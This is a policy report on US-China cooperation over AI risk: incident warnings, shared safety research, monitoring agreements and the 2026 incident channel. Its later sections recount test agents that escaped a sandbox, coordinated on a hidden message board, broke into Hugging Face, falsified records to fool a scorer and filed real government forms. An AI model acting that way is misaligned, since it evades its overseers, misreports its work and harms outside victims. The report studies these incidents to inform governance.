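# Incident warnings, shared safety research and monitoring agreements between the United States and China on AGI

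## The shared risks and the three tools

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and compete to gain economic, military and political advantage from them. An accident, a theft or a failure of control in one country could still harm the other. Officials and researchers on both sides have proposed three ways for the countries to manage this risk: warn each other of AI incidents, share research on safety and security, and let each other check compliance with agreed limits on AI development. In 2026 the two governments agreed to resume an official dialogue on AI, which had lapsed after May 2024, and to open a channel for messages about incidents.

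### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, uses nearly the same definition, but usage varies. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, lets each contributor choose a definition. The political scientist Sarah Kreps requires autonomous reasoning, learning and planning across many domains. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, prefers to ask which computer-based jobs a machine can do better and more cheaply than a person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in most fields. Since September 2026, however, US government texts have used "super intelligence"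 or "SI" for AI in general, so a "super intelligence" incident in an American statement may involve any AI system.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, three leading Chinese developers, do this. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. Compute is the calculation used to train or run a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that DeepSeek used about a fifth of that to train R1, released in January 2025.

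Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives several reasons why developers cannot yet rule this out. They train models on more data than people can review, and they understand little of what happens inside those models. Much recent training also works by trial and error with rewards, and a model can earn a reward for code that looks right to a human but does not solve the problem.

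### How harm could cross the border

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out long tasks with little human guidance. With an internet connection, it can reach computers in any country. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers exchange AI models, and falsified logs, according to a Reuters account relayed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither victim was Chinese, but the Australian case shows that an agent from one country can get into another government's systems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would probably focus on cases with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

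Stolen weights could be used to do damage even if the model never malfunctions. Brundage judged in 2025 that frontier companies were far from able to keep out skilled state hackers, and that a thief might use the model more recklessly than its maker. Criminals or terrorists could also obtain a stolen copy and run it without the developer's safeguards. Tests of open-weight models give some idea of what such people can already get. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's technical contact with AI developers, examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model well below the newest frontier systems in cyber tasks. It still completed a simulated break-in after the testers gave it a foothold in the network, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight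 AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded company. A thief who took the weights of a stronger closed model would have more capability than Kimi K3 offers.

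Help with biological or chemical weapons is the misuse that could kill the most people, but the evidence on it is thinner. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence between great powers and worries more that it would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), government testers asked an open-weight Chinese model sensitive biological questions. It answered far more of them than the American models in the comparison, though fewer than other Chinese models. The testers scored willingness and detail but not accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the answers would help someone make a weapon. They also warned that anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals altogether. Whichever country's model had helped the attacker, a chemical attack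 would mostly harm the place where it happened, but a contagious pathogen could reach both countries wherever it was released.

Another danger is that one government mistakes an accident for a deliberate attack. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that an AI system could cause this through a false alarm, a misclassification or an unplanned cyber action. The officials who must respond may have little time or information to tell a technical failure from an attack, and may retaliate if they already expect hostility. Kreps argues that in the years before AGI, a government that cannot see what its rival has will tend to assume the worst. Progress in AI is harder to observe than missiles, which can be counted, because it sits in datasets,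 proprietary code and private computing clusters.

Rivalry may also make accidents more likely. Brundage argues that companies and countries that fear coming second will cut corners on safety. He observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy under which it might relax its safeguards if competitors did so, and that outside testing of new models had shrunk to days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for months. He concedes that better procedures explain part of the change. His examples come from American and British laboratories competing for customers, so applying them to governments is an inference, though a reasonable one where the prize is military. Kreps disagrees about speed. She thinks the danger lies in a long, murky approach to AGI, and that a quick race in which each side could observe the other's progress might be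 safer than a slow one in secret. Both want the rivals to see more of each other's work. Kreps asks for published evaluations and visible compute use, and Brundage asks for safety standards that outsiders verify.

### Three tools, from the least demanding to the most

Under incident notification, one government voluntarily tells the other about a particular AI event. The sender describes what happened and which systems the event may reach, and perhaps shares technical traces that would help the other side find an intruder. The message may expose a weakness in the sender's systems, and the recipient may dismiss a true warning or act on a false one.

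Sharing safety and security research means handing over methods, such as tests for dangerous abilities, techniques that make a model refuse criminal requests, or designs for protecting model weights. Much of this research is dual-use, meaning it can make AI systems safer but also more capable or more dangerous. For example, a test for hacking skill might help a rival train a model that is better at hacking.

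Under a monitoring agreement, each side accepts limits or disclosures, such as a cap on the compute used for one training run, and shares enough information about its chips, data centres or models for the other to verify that it is complying. These checks may expose military and commercial secrets, or they may miss a hidden project and allow the side that cheated to get ahead of the side that complied.

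Incident notification between governments depends on incident reporting, a company's duty under domestic law to tell its own government about an AI event. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need such a duty and then have to agree on how serious an event must be before one tells the other. A warning channel is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting what either may build. It could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it would not slow a race. Of the three tools, only a monitoring agreement directly restrains what the two countries do, and it depends on verification, the technical and human means of checking that both keep to it.

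The order is rough, because a government might reasonably rather let foreigners read a data centre's electricity meter than give them its best method for finding flaws in a model.

### Three meanings of trust

In debates about these tools, "trust" covers the beliefs that the other government means well, that it is competent, and that its claims can be checked. A government can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Suppose Beijing warns Washington that an experimental agent has escaped from a Chinese laboratory and is probing American power companies. US officials would want to know whether Beijing means to help or is covering for a deliberate attack, and whether Chinese officials really know what the agent is doing. They would also look for logs or network traffic that could confirm the account without relying on Beijing's word.

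The American and Chinese governments have little trust in each other's intentions. A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November describes the free release of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Xiao recounts that China's national vulnerability database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that the technology company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao also describes a shortage of competence, separate from any ill will. Companies, universities and specialist groups hold most of the knowledge about frontier risks, while the officials with the power to handle a national crisis may lack that knowledge.

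Good verification can make up for doubts about intentions, because a government that can confirm a claim has less need to trust whoever made it. Verification helps less with incompetence, because a government cannot disclose an AI system's escape if its own companies have failed to notice it.

### How close the two countries are

Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI compiles an index from many tests, and every model at the top of it has been American since 2023. Chinese models have followed seven months later on average, with a range of four to fourteen months, in data that end in December 2025. In spring 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind and found that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cited an independent index on which the gap held steady, and suggested that CAISI probably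 had a political agenda. By July CAISI had found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall and one from February in cyber tasks. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, UK AISI put Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

Percentages make the two countries look closer. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives Stanford University's AI Index figure of 2.7% for the gap between the best models, and The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* gives 3% on a single benchmark in the autumn. The measured gap depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level science questions, against 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 21% on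 a test of building working software exploits, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. An average over tests that every leading model nearly passes will show near parity even when large differences remain on harder work.

Public release dates can also understate the American lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months to the lead. It also cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of their Chinese counterparts. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag might grow to nine months. The rankings of individual models change even faster. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according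 to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

A lead of this size leaves both governments uneasy. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talk of cooperation. A larger American lead might not reassure Washington either. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people there how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer.

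### Why forecasts of AGI differ

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps assumes in the same volume that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. They disagree partly about what counts as AGI, since Brundage leaves out robots and physical work and Kreps requires flexible judgement under uncertainty on strategically important matters. The rest of the disagreement is about how far present methods will go. Brundage expects training by trial and error to make models better than humans at any task where a computer can score the attempts. Kreps does not derive her range.

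Writers in 2026 still disagreed about when AGI would arrive. CNAS declined to forecast a date and asked what would follow if AGI were imminent or already here, adding that its arrival might not be a single event or be visible from outside. Its analysts also found that AGI had become a higher priority for Beijing but not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) wrote in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that recent evidence suggested earlier dates than people had expected. A government that takes the early dates seriously would have to plan on getting any of the three tools working within perhaps a year or two, while Kreps's range would allow decades.

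## The dialogue and incident channel agreed in 2026

By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had worked on the channel with Chinese officials. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, which would be a small part of shared safety research. The two governments' summaries of their September agreement contain no limits on AI development for either side to monitor.

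### The first attempt, 2023 to 2024

American and Chinese leaders first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023 in Woodside, California. President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed convinced then that the two governments needed an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Officials began an intergovernmental dialogue in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, describes a constructive exchange on risks, governance and economic development. Zhang (2024) reported in the state newspaper China Daily that both sides acknowledged risks as well as opportunities. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or set of rules (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After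 Trump Visit*).

Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a less friendly account. A large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced technology to China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point to the make-up of the delegations and want each government to pair senior officials with technical experts. That would help if the Chinese officials had underrated the danger because they did not understand the technology, but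 much less if they understood it and thought that Washington was using safety to justify holding China back.

In November 2024, in Peru, the two governments reached an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons, but accounts of it differ. The Los Angeles Times describes an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, describes a more modest agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. Under the second description, a government could still use software to sort radar data or draft options for a commander, while leaving the decision to launch to a person. The second description is safer to rely on. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who wants to build on the agreement, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

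Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but he found the administration not very interested and more inclined to leave AI alone, and the dialogue lapsed.

### The Beijing summit and the planned "protocol"

American interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On the Sunday before the summit, a senior official said the White House wanted such a channel but had not decided how formal it should be. Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

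Some Chinese specialists had asked for talks before Mythos appeared. aisafetychina records that at Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing between 13 and 15 May. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail (2026). He meant groups such as criminals and terrorists, whom neither government wants to arm, so the aim requires little trust in the other side's intentions. It could still burden the two countries unequally, because the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic are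 not. A protocol that covered every way a criminal could get hold of a model would therefore demand more of the Chinese companies, while one limited to theft would mostly protect the American ones.

The Chinese government confirmed less. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, announced on 19 May that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had suggested a wider agenda by calling for a "race to the top" on safety.

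Chinese specialists also wanted a wider agenda, though they were not speaking for their government. Sun told AFP that the talks might go beyond those of 2024 and cover social effects such as youth unemployment. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views aisafetychina summarises, wanted both sides to exchange incident reports and model evaluation methods, and warned that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington alone defined. She also objected to treating open-source models and scientific exchange as threats in the name of AI security. Bessent, by contrast, said at the time of the summit that the United States could have these discussions because it was ahead. If Chinese officials share Cai's view, they will resist a dialogue in which the leading country sets the terms.

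Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the first such talks under Trump would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, and that the dates were still undecided.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

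Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The weekend before, Bessent had focused on the incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). American officials announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met. The summit at first seemed to have produced nothing formal on AI, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described it that way on 25 September. Shortly before midnight, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government issued its own list of results on 26 September.

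Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American clauses, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the AI clause in the same English wording as Xinhua. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes that wording beside the American version.

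| Clause | American text, from Tulsa Today | Chinese text, from Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | No clause on the name; "AI" throughout |
| Dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
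| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The clauses on purpose and on the channel match word for word apart from the name of the technology, so officials probably agreed on the English wording together. The other differences are small. In the American version the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese version the two sides have agreed to create it. One version says "by November", which would allow a meeting in October, while the other says "in November". The Chinese-language version, CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) (roughly, "China and the US reach an eight-point consensus"),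 omits "bilateral" before "channel", but the meaning is the same because the sentence has "the two sides" setting it up.

It is less clear what the "next exchange" refers to. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took it to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen in November. But the Chinese version uses the same word, *duihua*, for both the new dialogue and the November event, which suggests a session of the dialogue, presumably among officials. Both governments also wrote of the "next" exchange without identifying the previous one.

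Trump wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China "attaches importance to" the American position and "respects the US side's wording", but it neither adopted the term nor denied Trump's account. The disagreement will do no harm as long as American officials keep using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But an official who gave the words their ordinary meaning might conclude that the channel does not cover hacking agents of only human ability, and such agents have caused the incidents known so far.

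Neither president presented the agreement as a step towards limiting AI. Before the summit, Trump wrote that "super intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China did too. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He also proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly guarding against malicious use.

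Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called that month for the industry to slow the development of frontier models. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media thought that Amodei was spreading fear to benefit the United States. Each government suspected that a slowdown would favour the other, so they could agree on little more than a channel that restrains neither. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, similarly judged in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still thought that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

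China Economic Net's commentary of 1 October, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) (roughly, "Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI"), proposed that the dialogue go further and address the limits of AI's use, the control of AI systems and the handling of sudden dangers, through shared experience and joint assessment. It also complained that technological and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for the two countries to cooperate. Chinese officials had steered the Geneva talks to the same grievance. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls off the agenda, along with open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. That would avoid a dispute the talks cannot settle, but it would also exclude the subject the Chinese side has most wanted to raise.

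The Chinese list also includes an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had announced faster work on it. An AI agent that broke into a military network would fall under both the memorandum and the AI channel, and the September texts do not specify which one officials should use first.

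### The exchange on testing models before release

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems", according to the prepared text quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel, which would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, Russia's state news agency.

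The exchange on testing goes further than the September texts, which mention only "views on risks and benefits". It is still an American expectation, since Bessent did not describe it as settled. "Best practices" would ordinarily mean methods, such as how to set up a test for hacking ability or how to decide that a model is too dangerous to release. If so, neither country would hand over an unreleased model or let the other's testers examine one. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended a similar exchange in July, a modest sharing of technical practice, without negotiation, on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems.

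Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because a company can add safeguards to a private model or withdraw it after finding a fault, but can't recall copies of weights it has published. Better tests in Chinese laboratories could therefore protect Americans from models that their own government does not regulate, which gives Washington a selfish reason to share some of what it knows. Bessent cautioned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, because their interests would not always coincide.

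Over six months Bessent had described the aim of the talks in several ways. In May he spoke of keeping models from non-state actors, in September he worked on the incident channel, and in November he spoke of testing and human judgement. A broad dialogue could pursue all these aims, but a government that wants to stop the spread of models would send different experts from one that wants to compare tests. Neither September text ranks the aims.

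### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported his account and noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

If the presidents did agree on this, they went well beyond the 2024 statement. Decisions to use nuclear weapons are rare, and a head of government would expect to make them personally. An army at war makes many smaller decisions, often within minutes, about what to watch, where to move and whom to attack. A requirement that a human be "involved" in all of them could mean almost anything. For example, an officer who has a few seconds to approve each target a machine proposes is involved, but may contribute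 nothing to the decision.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, supports the understanding but raised a similar worry with VOA. He argued that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also pointed out that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than an opponent. That aim gives an army a reason to keep human review short, and its opponent will be tempted to do the same to keep up. Liao added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without these, negotiators will find it hard to decide where a human check would be most useful.

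Without a text, neither government can cite wording that the other has broken, and a later administration could deny that the understanding exists. An oral understanding between presidents may still serve as an instruction to their own officials, if they pass it on. VOA attributed the account to Bessent alone. In a speech about nine days earlier, he had already named human judgement as a subject for the dialogue, so the presidents may have endorsed a principle for officials to work out later.

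Trump's public remarks give little sign that he wants the dialogue to lead to rules. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but at the APEC summit he also said that "we have to watch it" and "we have to be careful".

### What the governments have left open

Each country's published text commits to the channel in one sentence. Neither names the office that will send or receive messages, and Berkowitz observed in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. In his November speech, Bessent limited the incidents to "serious" ones but did not define the term.

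The channel's staff will determine how quickly a warning becomes useful. A diplomat can pass on a message at once but may not be able to answer a question about how an intruding agent behaves. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the work would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could sit in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that if an incident touched nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, word should quickly reach both presidents. For such incidents, the channel would need people who can judge the technical facts and are senior enough to contact a president at any hour.

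Triolo considered an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country a likely trigger for a message. This trigger is useful because officials can often establish that a break-in occurred before they know why. Sisson divides incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that learns of an accident in one of its own laboratories usually knows more than the other side and can warn it. If a criminal group carries out an attack, both governments want to find it. If one of the two governments is responsible, it would be unlikely to admit it, and the other might use the channel to demand an explanation. A channel that handles accusations as well as warnings needs different rules, because officials who fear that an admission will count against them have a reason to stay silent.

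The September texts also leave the contents of a message undecided. They do not require either side to name the company or model involved, describe the method of attack or supply technical evidence. A warning could expose its sender's weaknesses, and the United States may face this risk first because American models were behind the known 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and in Australia. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in periods of high tension, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Neither text has a confidentiality rule.

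The texts also do not establish what the recipient of a message must do. Neither government has publicly promised to acknowledge a message, report what it finds in its own networks or hold back from retaliation while the sender investigates. They could set such rules in a secret working document, as governments often do with crisis procedures. Proposals call for a standing group of officials, modeled on military talks about accidents at sea, that would meet regularly and could write these rules.

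It is unclear whether officials held the November exchange as planned, or whether either government can yet send a message through the channel. Bessent had expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. The following week VOA reported the understanding on military decisions but did not mention a session of the dialogue or the opening of the channel. The presidents' next chance to announce either was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where observers expected them to meet for the fourth time that year, according to The Straits Times.

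## What a warning would have required in the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face can serve as a test of the planned incident channel because Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators have all published accounts of it. We can use the dates in those accounts to estimate when a warning could have reached Beijing if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital or ministry instead.

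### From the first signals to the full reports

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never intended to release, which drove most of the attack. To see their full ability, OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards and confined the models to a "sandbox", a computing environment meant to have no route to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the models, working as agents, reached the internet on 8 July by exploiting a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. From 11 to 13 July they used these to enter the company's systems, run code on 41 of its servers and copy four private collections of source code.

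METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received an impossible task by mistake, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. The investigators had to use AI tools for much of the reading and said the tools were often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

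METR concluded that the agents in the attack mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, while OpenAI's report describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Because these explanations still differed after weeks of study, an American official could not have given Beijing a dependable answer if it had asked about the motive in July. Some of the evidence was also false. The agents believed the scorer would check their records, so they worked on ways to alter them, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A government that attached such records to a warning might unknowingly pass on false ones.

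Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's own account. METR did not examine how the company had handled the early signs.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
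| 5 July | Responders discover that agents have taken over an internal server | The responders, who take the server offline; tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent | The public, but nobody knows whose agent it was |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
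| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | The public |

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

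Tracing the attack required matching records from both companies, which a channel that carried only one-way announcements could not have done. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation. Two friendly companies could settle this in a day. For two rival governments to do the same, a Chinese ministry would have to tell foreigners what an intruder had taken, and an American company would have to show Beijing details of its internal network.

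### Incidents that took longer to surface

Notification took far longer in Australia. An OpenAI agent gained access to a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after the company knew. Australia is a close American ally, so suspicion between governments can hardly explain the delay.

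Anthropic also took months to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The model sent the tip in July, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), and Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Another test model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

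In August, Nolan (2026) reported that Meta had become the third large American developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed nothing similar by late July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cautioned that their silence did not rule out incidents.

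### If the victim had been Chinese

If the agents had found credentials for a Chinese hospital or ministry and spent the same three days inside its network, nobody in Washington would have known on 13 July, because OpenAI did not know. The victim would probably have noticed first, as Hugging Face did, and told the Chinese authorities.

Chinese investigators would then have had to explain a skilled, automated intrusion. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model powered the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* reported that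 safety restrictions on American models had kept Hugging Face from using them to assess the attack's origin, so it turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2. A Chinese ministry would also have had access to that model.

If the investigators had also found an OpenAI server's name in their logs, they might well have suspected the US government. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, to imagine a foreign state doing the same to an American company. He thought Americans would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and answer with an indictment or sanctions. Chinese officials could reasonably judge an American intrusion the same way. If the hospital had noticed on 16 July, those officials would have had four days to decide on a response before anyone at OpenAI could have corrected them.

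Activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered the alert that set off its investigation on 19 July, so the company would probably have found the stolen credentials on 20 July even if a Chinese victim had kept quiet. It is much less clear whom OpenAI would have called. Its account of its first response mentions affected companies, outside lawyers and security experts, but no government office. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not specify when. On 23 July The National (2026) could not establish whether the White House or the federal cyber agencies had been told, and the FBI declined to comment.

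CAISI was an obvious candidate. OpenAI already took part in its programme for testing models before release, but that programme is voluntary (Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)), and the main model in the attack was never going to be released. The government was also at an early stage of planning for such events. In May, an official from CAISI and another from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had given a presentation subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space" (Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*).

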